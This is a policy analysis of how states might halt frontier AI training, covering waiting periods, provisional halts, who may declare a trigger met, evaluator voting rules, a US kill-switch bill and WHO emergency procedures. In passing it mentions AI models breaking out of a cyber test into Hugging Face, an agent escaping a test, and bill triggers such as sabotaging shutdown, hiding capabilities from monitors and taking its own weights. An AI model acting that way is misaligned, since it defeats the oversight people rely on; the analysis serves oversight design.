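Anthropic has slowed down without an incident prompting it. Amodei disclosed on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He called the delay "very substantial in a race" where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay pushes the model into January, and Anthropic has moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

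Both descriptions of the delay can be fair. A company delayed by six weeks may lose much of its lead over a rival. The same six weeks amount to about 2 points on the scale used for the safety margin, which is less than the typical error in a single measurement.

The company's 14-day waiting period lets training continue and restricts only the use of the new model for AI research. As worded, the commitment starts when training ends, so it is unclear whether researchers may use a nearly finished version before then. Under the legal version that Amodei proposes, the wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

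Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate, and even his total of 84 days assumes that no progress happens during the waits.

In practice, researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added this to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI development might accelerate. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, less than half of Häggström's figure, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not slow development enough to gain the year or two he had hoped for.

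These results depend on a forecasting model with very uncertain assumptions, but the reasoning behind them is sound. Häggström is right that two weeks is far too short if the aim is to delay superintelligence.

A waiting period can also give testers time to examine a model before it influences the next one. Two weeks is enough for some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to break into AISI's Zero Energy network, so a dozen attempts would fit easily. To test automated AI research, Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents six days per project, and experts then had to grade the papers. A 60-day wait could fit several rounds of that test. A laboratory trial of whether a model helps people make biological weapons takes at least three months, longer than even a 90-day wait. If the tests finish in time and the model meets the trigger, the parties can halt before it has done any work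 on its successor. A long enough wait therefore prevents part of the acceleration that makes the safety margin so hard to calculate.

Lifland and colleagues suggest a much longer delay, under which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. At 1.5 points a month, those models would be 13.5 points behind the frontier. If growth doubled, they would be 27 points behind, so the rule automatically becomes stricter when progress speeds up. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research have little reason to object to the rule, since they would expect it to change little. The public would also probably get to use each model before it helped with AI research, whereas companies now often have the best models to themselves.

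The nine-month rule has no trigger, so a company would have to follow it even if its newest model were harmless. A and B could adopt it as a permanent rule and keep the halt for emergencies. They would still need auditors who can tell AI research from other work.

### Provisional halts and automatic expiry

A provisional halt takes effect on limited evidence and ends on a fixed date unless the parties confirm it. It lets them act before they are sure, which shortens the delay the safety margin has to cover, and the end date limits the damage if they were wrong.

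The test in the earlier worked example flagged 170 of 1,000 models, 80 of them dangerous and 90 harmless. If each flag led to a separate one-year halt, the harmless models would cause 90 × 12 = 1,080 months of needless halting. Suppose instead that each halt lasts two months while a second team runs an equally good test, and continues for the rest of the year only if that test is also positive. The second test clears 81 of the 90 harmless models. Needless halting falls by three-quarters to 270 months, made up of 90 × 2 months for the first stage and 9 × 10 months for the second.

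But the second test also misses 16 of the 80 dangerous models, so training resumes on those too. States that want to halt training at a 1% chance of danger would have to keep the halts on all 97 models that the second test clears. Automatic expiry puts the burden of proof on those who want to extend a halt.

When a halt is about to expire, one state may want to renew it while the other wants it to end. If renewal requires both to agree, either can end the halt by refusing, but if the halt continues until both agree to lift it, either can prolong it indefinitely, perhaps to give its own companies time to catch up. One compromise is to let either state renew the halt once, for another two months, and require both to agree to any further renewal. This gives a worried government time to gather better evidence without letting it stop the other's industry for years.

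Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such agreements might end. A fixed time limit followed by a vote on extension is simple, has good precedents, and leaves no dispute about whether the limit has expired. It can also serve as a stopgap while the parties work out better conditions. But developers who expect the restrictions to lapse will use the time to prepare, and lobbyists will know when to apply pressure. A two-month halt may delay the next model by much less than two months, since a company can collect data, install chips and plan experiments in the meantime.

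Finke recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organisation works out when development can safely proceed, with a right for states to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Withdrawal would require four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The notice period is meant to let the parties stay ahead of an outsider that has just acquired enough chips to compete. It would also prevent A and B from using withdrawal to escape a two-month provisional halt, though either could leave during a much longer one.

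The first period should be long enough to produce evidence that could change the decision. Six weeks might be enough for cyberattacks or AI research, but it would be too short for a biology trial that takes three months, because the parties would have to renew without having learned much. It would make more sense to set a separate period for each capability.

The longer a halt lasts, the riskier it is to end. Lifland and colleagues warn that unused computing power can build up under an international agreement and could lead to very rapid progress if the agreement collapses. If the chip supply grows fivefold a year during a halt, the rate at which the largest training runs have been growing, developers could start a run about 2.2 times larger after six months and 25 times larger after two years. The safety margin would be too small for a jump of that size, so A and B would need to limit new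 chips during any halt they extend for a long time, or raise the permitted size of training runs in steps when it expires.

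## Who may declare that a trigger has been met

Before a halt can begin, someone has to judge whether State B's model meets the condition (the finding), and someone has to order the halt (the declaration). Company safety policies leave both to the company, but a treaty can assign them to different parties.

### Two jobs for two bodies

Suppose the agreement sets a pass mark of 30 research projects out of 40, and State B's new model completes 31. People who know AI research and can read the records have to check that the model finished all 31 without help. Whether two countries should stop training because of one project above the pass mark depends instead on how the harm of a needless halt compares with the good of a warranted one, and testers know no more about that than anyone else.

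Letting one body both test models and decide whether to halt training also puts pressure on the test results. Testers who know that a score just above the threshold will idle every frontier data centre in two countries may start to doubt whether a borderline success should count. Ministers who control the testing could ask for reruns until the model scores below it. If testers must publish their result before politicians discuss it, a government can still refuse to act, but it can't hide the result it is ignoring.

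Separating the finding from the political decision can delay a halt, because a report may wait weeks for a minister to act on it. The length of the delay depends on how the agreement connects the two steps. In the loosest arrangement, the political body can do what it likes with the finding, much as the World Health Organization's director-general hears from an expert committee before deciding whether to declare an emergency. In the tightest, a positive finding starts the halt automatically. A and B could also choose something in between, where the halt starts unless the political body votes to stop it, similar to the "snapback" of UN sanctions.

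The testers should be asked a narrow question. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British AI institute's view that evaluations cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function", meaning they can't give confident assurance that a system is safe. A and B can ask whether the model passed the tests on the treaty's list and how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities. Whoever makes the declaration then has to decide what to do about the remaining doubt.

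### Seven candidates

These are rough judgements of who might declare a halt, assuming that a company in State B trained the model in question:

| Who declares | Access | Expertise | Speed | Legitimacy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Full | Highest | Days | Low | None |
| State B's government | Whatever its law demands | Moderate | Days to weeks | High at home, low in State A | Low |
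| A network of AI safety institutes | Good at home, poor abroad | High in a few countries | Weeks | Moderate | Moderate |
| A new international agency | Whatever the treaty grants | Must be built up | Weeks to months | High among members | Fairly high |
| A political body with an expert panel | Second-hand | High on the panel | Weeks to months | High | High on the panel only |
| Any single state | Poor for a rival's model | Varies | Days | Low | None |
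| An automatic rule | Needed only for the measurement | Built in beforehand | Immediate | High, if both states signed it | High, if nobody can tamper with the measurement |

No candidate does well in every column. Most of those that can act within days also have the strongest interest in whether a trigger is declared met.

### Companies and governments

Scholefield and colleagues report that some developers claim their experience with prompts lets them get better performance out of their models than outsiders can. They also report the worry that a company testing its own product has a conflict of interest.

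State A has little reason to believe State B's company if it reports that its model does *not* meet the condition. A report that the model does meet it is more credible, because the company is usually acting against its own interest. The exception is a company that is ahead and wants a halt to preserve its lead. Waiting weeks for outsiders to confirm the report would use up part of the safety margin. A developer's own admission should therefore be enough to start a short halt while other people check it, but not a long one.

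Governments have the same problem to a lesser degree, and they have powers that companies lack. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework for frontier AI. In its analysis of the proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology agrees that the government's classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers are real assets. But it points out that testing also requires access to the models, up-to-date methods and the developers' talent, and that the US government has none of these.

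OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, develop its methods jointly with industry. The institute warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. It thinks the government could perhaps do the testing faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers to examine.

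OpenAI's framework also provides for a finding without a declaration. CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release, but it could not block one, and a company could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests. Both plans deal with deployment, so neither would settle who can stop a training run.

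A national declaration is also weak because it binds only companies within reach of that country's law. State A can't order State B's company to do anything, and it has to take State B's word when State B's testers find nothing. Robert Trager and colleagues propose a partial remedy, an international organisation that would certify governments instead of models. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, so State B would risk losing trade if its testers were suspiciously lenient.

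### Institutes, panels and a new agency

Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, AI safety institutes from different countries decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the states must make sure development pauses. The institutes have the skilled staff to judge this, and several of them together look less partisan than one government. The British and American institutes have already jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

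Access is harder to arrange between rivals. The most revealing tests require permission to train the model further and access to its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Merlin Stein and colleagues, whose work the treaty proposal draws on, would reserve tests of critical risks for public bodies whose staff have security clearance. They would use private auditors where the risk is low, the information isn't very sensitive and there is a lot of testing to do.

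An institute may get this level of access only to models from its own country, so Scholefield and colleagues expect the institutes to recognise one another's results. That is reasonable between allies, but here State A would have to accept the finding of State B's institute about State B's model, which is what State A was worried about. A visiting team could partly avoid this problem by working in State B's secure rooms, where it would choose the tasks and watch the runs without taking the weights away.

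Article IV of a draft treaty published to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let a new international agency pause "a training run or class of training runs" if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause would last until the agency considers it safe to continue. The agency would receive the training code before a run starts, have supervised access to the data and get copies of the partly trained model on request.

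The same officials make the finding and the declaration, and one model's test results can stop other companies' training. But the power covers a fairly small part of what A and B have in mind. The draft bans the largest runs outright, so the agency monitors and pauses only runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

The draft also makes stopping much easier than starting:

- The article does not define "worrisome" or set a standard of proof.
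- It requires no vote of the member states before a pause.
- It lets states appeal against excessive delays in approving a run, but sets out no appeal against a pause.
- Exceptions for activities such as medical technology or safety evaluations need a two-thirds majority of the agency's executive council.

However, a proposed run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend this deadline as often as it likes.

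This makes sense in a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, but much less in one meant to allow training until somebody shows a danger. If A and B want to borrow the pause power, they should replace "worrisome" with their list of tests and add a quick appeal, with the pause staying in force while officials hear it.

The closely related *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a council that begins with only the United States and China. A small council means fewer governments have to agree to change the rules, and each of these two can verify compliance for itself. But a two-thirds majority of two members requires both, so either could veto any exception.

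An expert panel advising a political body is probably the easiest of these for governments to accept, because the panel's advice would not bind them. However, the panel depends on others for data, and the political body may be slow to act. This arrangement would suit decisions that can wait, such as revising the list of tests each year or judging whether a long halt should end.

### One state alone, or no decision at all

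A and B could let either state declare a halt by itself. This is quick, and the other state can't veto it. The state that declares a halt also stops its own companies, which should discourage whichever state is ahead from making frivolous declarations. A state that has fallen behind has much less to lose and might welcome any excuse to stop the other. Limiting each state to, for example, one declaration a year and a halt of no more than two months would make the power harder to abuse.

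An automatic rule avoids this by removing the choice. The halt begins if the model completes 30 projects or its score on a combined index passes a fixed number, so there is no declaring body to lobby. But the dispute then shifts to whoever takes the measurement, because a change of method like Epoch AI's in November could start or prevent a halt even if no model's capabilities changed.

Automatic rules can also make mistakes that any sensible person would notice, such as crediting a model with 31 projects when it found the answers online. They are better suited to starting a short halt than a long one. They could save most of the month that the safety margin allowed for settling the finding and declaring a halt.

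### Five institutes take a vote

If several bodies make findings, the agreement also needs a voting rule, which can matter more than who votes. Suppose five institutes test the same model. Each has an 80% chance of flagging a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless one, and their errors are independent.

The chance that all five miss a dangerous model is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, so at least one catches it 99.97% of the time. The chance that all five correctly clear a harmless model is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so at least one raises a false alarm 41% of the time. A majority requires three, four or five votes. With a dangerous model, the chances of getting exactly these numbers of votes are 20.48%, 40.96% and 32.77%, or about 94% in total.

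The last column of the table gives the chance that a model is dangerous if it gets exactly that many votes, assuming, as before, a 10% chance before any testing:

| Votes needed for a halt | Dangerous models caught | False alarms among harmless models | Chance of danger with exactly this many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 41% | 0.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 8.1% | 7% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.9% | 74% |
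| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.05% | 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.001% | 99.97% |

The number of votes required sets the standard of proof. States that want to halt at a 1% chance of danger should act on two votes, and states whose threshold is 10% or 50% should wait for three. With these numbers, it rarely makes sense to act on a single vote, because the other four institutes have looked and found nothing.

Requiring unanimity is worse because here it misses two-thirds of dangerous models. Diplomats often like unanimity because it protects every member from being outvoted. But when four institutes say yes and one says no, the chance that the model is dangerous is already 99%, and a government that insists on the fifth vote is asking to be allowed to keep training at those odds.

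If A and B were the only voters, they would have the same two options as with two indicators. They would get many false alarms if either vote could trigger a halt, or miss many dangers if a halt needed both. Adding voters from other countries would let them choose a rule between those extremes, which is a practical reason for a bilateral agreement to use a wider network of testers.

### Five votes from one test

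All of this assumes that the institutes make mistakes independently. If all five use the same tasks or the same weak tools, they will probably be wrong about the same models. In the extreme case, their results always agree, and every voting rule performs the same as a single institute, catching 80% of dangerous models with a 10% false alarm rate.

Reality is probably somewhere in the middle. Suppose the five results are identical for half of all models and independent for the other half. A majority vote now catches

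0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 94% = 87%

of dangerous models, and its false alarms rise to

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.9% = 5.4%.

So it misses more than twice as many dangerous models as before and raises about six times as many false alarms. Unanimity loses its one advantage, because its false alarm rate rises from almost zero to 5%.

Institutes are likely to make the same mistakes. Good tests take months to build, so institutes will be tempted to borrow one another's, and the developer gives them all the same version of the model. Mutual recognition makes the problem worse, because if only one of five institutes had access to the weights and the other four endorse its result, all five votes depend on one test.

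A and B should therefore count how many different kinds of test give a positive result, instead of how many institutes report one. One team could give the model research projects, another could train it further on research tasks and measure how much it improves, and a third could check the company's records for how much its research has sped up. Two positive results from different methods would be stronger evidence than five from the same method.

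It would be reasonable for two votes out of five to start a provisional halt automatically, and for a council of both states to decide whether to extend it. Among the 1,000 models in the earlier example, 100 of them dangerous, this rule would stop 99 dangerous models and about 73 harmless ones, compared with 80 dangerous and 90 harmless under the single test. Even if half the results were identical, it would stop about 90 dangerous models and 82 harmless ones, which is still better than the single test on both counts. However, running five tests costs more, and the halt can't start until the second positive result is in.

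### Testers and scientists without the power to halt

As of early December 2026, no international body can declare a halt to AI training. Several could help to make a finding.

The United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and a few other governments formed an international network of AI institutes in November 2024. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, but the network can't demand access to a model or order anyone to stop training. China was not a founding member. In early 2025, according to Scholefield and colleagues, it had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. A halt that covered both the United States and China would need a Chinese tester whose findings the Chinese government would accept as its own.

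The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, after member states promised one in the Global Digital Compact. Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis had recommended that the panel report on the benefits of AI as well as the risks, so that as many countries as possible would take part, and that it involve policymakers, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. That approach is good for building a shared understanding of the science over several years, but poorly suited to finding out within days whether a particular state's model passed a test. The panel also has no right to examine models.

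Evaluators placed inside AI companies come closest to having the access needed to determine whether a trigger has been met. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators, and METR and Redwood Research have already done similar work at companies' invitation.

A company can still limit the evaluators it invites. OpenAI, for example, confined the two groups' study of the Hugging Face breach to one week. Invited evaluators can publish what they find if their agreement with the company allows it, but they can't stop a run, and the company need not invite them again. For A and B, embedded evaluators would need a legal right to stay, a salary that doesn't come from the company, and a duty to report a positive result to both states within days. Even then, evaluators who spend a year in the same office as the researchers may come to see things their way, so they should probably rotate.

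### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a two-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
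2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

This is a decent structure for producing a finding, because it covers training as well as release and has someone other than the research team read the results. But the outside auditor checks the company's controls, not whether a model has met a condition, and the directors at the top owe their position to the company. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

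The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Such a law could require the auditor to report certain results to the government, and a body with the power to declare that a trigger has been met would then be able to act on those results.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compare the planned US–China channel for AI incidents to the Cold War "red telephone". Bessent has described it as a direct way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident. Neither government has said publicly which incidents qualify.

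That gap could itself be dangerous. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack unless the two share criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond. An AI agent that escapes from a test in one country and breaks into a ministry in the other would look much like espionage. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes the related point that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis happens.

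The Chinese commerce ministry announced that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first AI dialogue during trade talks in New York, according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The next round was due in November. Before the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would use the dialogue there to share testing methods and create the alert channel. Shared methods would help A and B, since two governments that have never compared tests are unlikely to agree on a finding.

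Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials held the separate session planned for that month. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to establish minimum guardrails and that, by Trump's account, they talked about superintelligence without defining it specifically. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

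A government that receives a message through the channel has no duty to act. An agreement could specify that certain messages sent through it, such as "our model has passed 30 projects", start a provisional halt on both sides. The governments would first have to agree on the definition that their presidents left out.

### The American shutdown bill

In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give one federal department the power to order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Congress had not reached consensus on any federal framework for AI at the time. The Commerce Department had already used export controls in June to temporarily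 block access to new Anthropic models.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would make both the finding and the declaration, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The trigger is a "covered incident" outside structured testing, which means any of the following:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut an AI system down
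- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting at its own weights without permission

The Secretary could then order the company to cut off users, stop the model from producing output or shut it down. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request is denied. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its AI, the bill's minimum, would owe a full year of that revenue after 25 days, though the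 largest developers could hold out for far longer.

The announcement from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes orders against an AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower because it requires the Secretary to determine that an incident has occurred. A model that had passed every test on A and B's list would not qualify without such an incident.

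Even the Hugging Face breach might not have qualified. The models broke out during a cyber test, so OpenAI could have argued that the incident happened during structured testing, although the company they broke into was not part of the test. The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means a particular model, this excludes unreleased prototypes, one of which took part in the breach, and every model in its first calendar year on sale. The department could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do every year.

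An order would apply only to the company responsible for the incident, and the actions the bill lists all concern running or using a model. The Secretary might try to include training, because the list isn't exhaustive and the order only has to be "proportionate". But competitors could keep training similar models while that company's product was switched off.

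## How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

Since 2007, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has had the power to declare a *public health emergency of international concern*. No official has a comparable power over AI, so WHO's system is the closest working model for making a single international declaration quickly on incomplete evidence. The rules are in the International Health Regulations, which WHO says legally bind 196 countries. A declaration lets the director-general recommend measures, but governments decide whether to follow them.

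### From a local outbreak to a declaration

An emergency has to meet three conditions. It must be an extraordinary event, it must endanger other states through the international spread of disease, and it must potentially require a coordinated international response. The regulations don't specify a number of cases or deaths. The procedure normally goes like this:

1. **Notification.** National officials assess urgent reports within 48 hours and tell WHO about any potential emergency within 24 hours of the assessment.
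2. **Verification.** If WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, it asks the state concerned to confirm the report. The state has 24 hours to give an initial reply.
3. **Consultation.** The director-general discusses a possible declaration with the affected state. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the process continues without the state's consent.
4. **Advice.** The director-general picks an Emergency Committee from a roster of experts. It should include at least one expert nominated by the affected state, which can present its case but can't have the meeting postponed.
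5. **Decision.** The director-general makes the final decision and issues temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless renewed.

States must notify the World Health Organization of some events that fall well short of an emergency. *Global Public Health Security* explains that officials assess whether the event's impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on trade and travel. If the answer to any two of these four questions is yes, the state must notify. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, a state must report even a single case without going through the questions.

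States A and B could use the same arrangement, with developers reporting any result on a short list without having to decide whether it justified a halt. The list should be fairly specific, since *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) concluded that more prescriptive criteria and better training could improve the results of the WHO test.

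### Too soon in 2009, too late in 2014

The first declaration, on 25 April 2009, concerned swine flu, a new H1N1 influenza virus. The committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* records the committee's modest initial advice, which was to increase surveillance for unusual outbreaks of flu-like illness.

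Most of the later controversy concerned WHO's separate six-phase pandemic scale. WHO raised swine flu to phase 6, the highest, on 11 June. The phases measured how widely a virus had spread, and most swine flu cases turned out to be mild. Some governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6, so manufacturers stood to gain from the announcement. In 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money. An investigation in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, found that some experts who had worked on WHO's influenza guidance had also been paid by drug companies.

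WHO kept the committee members' names secret, supposedly to protect them from pressure, which made the suspicions hard to answer. A review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg reported in 2011 that it found no evidence of commercial influence on the decisions, but criticised the secrecy. The charge of overreaction is also weaker than it looked in 2010, because researchers later estimated that the virus killed about 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year.

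An AI alert could go wrong in the same way if it measured something other than danger, such as how many companies had a capability. As with the contracts, if a halt automatically moves money to particular firms, people will suspect those firms of having caused it, whether or not they did.

In West Africa, WHO was instead criticized for declaring an emergency too late. Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, and in June the charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died, and the epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking found in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable and recommended an intermediate level of alert that WHO could use earlier.

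*Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* attributes part of the problem to the criteria. Officials were supposed to consider whether a country needed outside help, but this counted for less than factors such as the number of cases. It argues that needing help should be a primary condition, because an outbreak can overwhelm a weak health system while the count is still low. For AI, the equivalent would be asking whether a developer can contain its model without help, which might reveal a problem before the model does much damage.

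### Two divided committees

The committee on COVID-19 had 15 members and met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and again on 30 January, according to *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020), which was written by one of the members. At the first meeting the members split roughly in half, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency. At the second they recommended a declaration, and he made one the same day.

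Confirmed cases rose from about 580 to about 7,800 between the two meetings, although some of the increase came from more testing. An independent panel led by Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. An earlier declaration would have gained a week, but the panel was even more critical of governments, many of which did little during February.

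Tedros acted differently over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox. The committee advised against a declaration in June 2022. When it met again on 21 July, nine members were against and six in favour. Two days later, Tedros became the first director-general to declare an emergency without the committee's support. By then, more than 16,000 cases had been reported in 75 countries.

The main advantage of having a single decider is that one person can act on a minority's view, while a divided committee tends to make no decision and so leaves things as they are. Acting on a minority's view is reasonable when a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm. But the outcome then depends heavily on who holds the job. Tedros faced a split committee in both 2020 and 2022 and made opposite choices, perhaps because of what he had learned in 2020.

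Critics also doubt that the committees apply the criteria consistently. In *BMJ Global Health* in 2020, Lucia Mullen and colleagues reviewed 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks. They found that committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely and failed to explain which ones an outbreak had met. In 2018 and 2019, for example, a committee declined three times to recommend declaring an emergency over Ebola in eastern Congo, then recommended it at its fourth meeting. After the third meeting, its acting chair argued that a declaration had little to offer and could do a lot of harm, though the three conditions don't include whether a declaration would help. *From PHEIC to PHECs* notes that the committees' membership and deliberations have also drawn frequent scrutiny.

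An AI committee would face much more pressure to think this way, since a halt would do far more economic damage than a health recommendation. Separating the finding from the decision would also help, as long as whoever decides must publish any other reasons for waiting.

### Ebola in 2026: declaring first

On 17 May 2026, Tedros declared an emergency over an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before the committee had met. It was the first time this had happened (WHO, 2026). He had consulted both countries' health ministers, and the committee agreed with him when it met two days later.

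WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) goes through the three conditions in turn, which is what Mullen and colleagues had found missing:

- **Extraordinary event.** Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than the official count. There was no approved vaccine or treatment for this species of the virus.
- **Risk to other states.** Two travellers from Congo, with no apparent link to each other, had tested positive in Uganda's capital within 24 hours.
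- **Coordinated response.** Countries needed to work together to find out how far the virus had spread and to control it.

The first version of the statement also listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa. A second test came back negative, and WHO corrected the text the same day. The mistake didn't affect the decision because so much other evidence supported it. A training halt that depended on one test score would be much more vulnerable to such an error.

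Acting quickly didn't contain the epidemic, however. In August, WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reported that Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July, but that Congo had about 5,000 cases and the number was growing rapidly. The committee blamed armed conflict, lost trust in the authorities and poor coverage of basic measures such as contact tracing. By 17 November there had been more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to WHO (2026).

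An AI halt would be easier to carry out in one respect, because frontier training happens in a limited number of large data centres. But if A and B haven't prepared inspectors and shutdown procedures, a declaration made within a day won't achieve much for them either.

### The new "pandemic emergency"

In June 2024, WHO's member states added a higher level of alert. A *pandemic emergency* is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

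- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and closely coordinated international action across whole governments and societies.

The director-general declares a pandemic emergency by the same procedure as a public health emergency of international concern. The declaration can come before the worst has happened, because a high risk is enough to meet each of the first three conditions, which are wide international spread, overwhelmed health systems, and substantial social or economic disruption. A capability trigger also needs wording that covers high risk, because its purpose is to stop training before anyone is hurt.

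Stocking's panel, which had criticized the 2014 delay, wanted an alert *below* a full emergency. Negotiators considered such an "early action alert", but member states rejected it and added a level at the top instead. The old emergency is now WHO's second-highest alert, as Health Policy Watch's *Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat* points out. The 2026 Ebola epidemic did not qualify for the highest level in either May or August.

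The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. They bind every state that doesn't reject them by a deadline, which is much quicker than waiting for each state to ratify. Eleven states rejected them, including the United States, Germany, Canada and Brazil. Seven did so because they needed parliamentary approval first, and may join later. The United States objected on grounds of national sovereignty. Three other states were on a later timetable, so the amendments initially applied to 182 of the 196 parties.

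A and B could use the same opt-out method to update their list of tests. A global health system can still work with 182 members, but a halt treaty would fail if either of its two main parties rejected an update.

For AI, the lower levels would probably be the most useful. With the earlier pass mark of 30 research projects out of 40, A and B could add a watch below the two kinds of halt:

| Alert | Finding | Consequence |
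|---|---|---|
| Watch | A model completes 20 projects | The developer tells both states, and evaluators test more often |
| Provisional halt | Evaluators find a serious possibility that a model can complete 30 | Training stops for a few weeks |
| Full halt | A second team confirms the result | Training stops until the states meet the conditions for release |

A watch does little harm, so officials have less reason to delay declaring one, and it gives inspectors time to prepare. But a government that wants to avoid a halt might treat the watch as a sufficient response and go no further. An automatic move to a provisional halt would prevent this.

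Expiry dates don't guarantee that an alert will end. WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still extending it in late 2025.

### What happens to countries that report

In his May 2026 declaration, Tedros thanked Congo and Uganda for their "frankness". WHO also advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, because such measures push people towards unmonitored crossings and damage local economies. The next day, the United States suspended entry for foreign nationals who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. CDC (2026), the American public health agency, lists several renewals of the suspension, the latest on 11 October.

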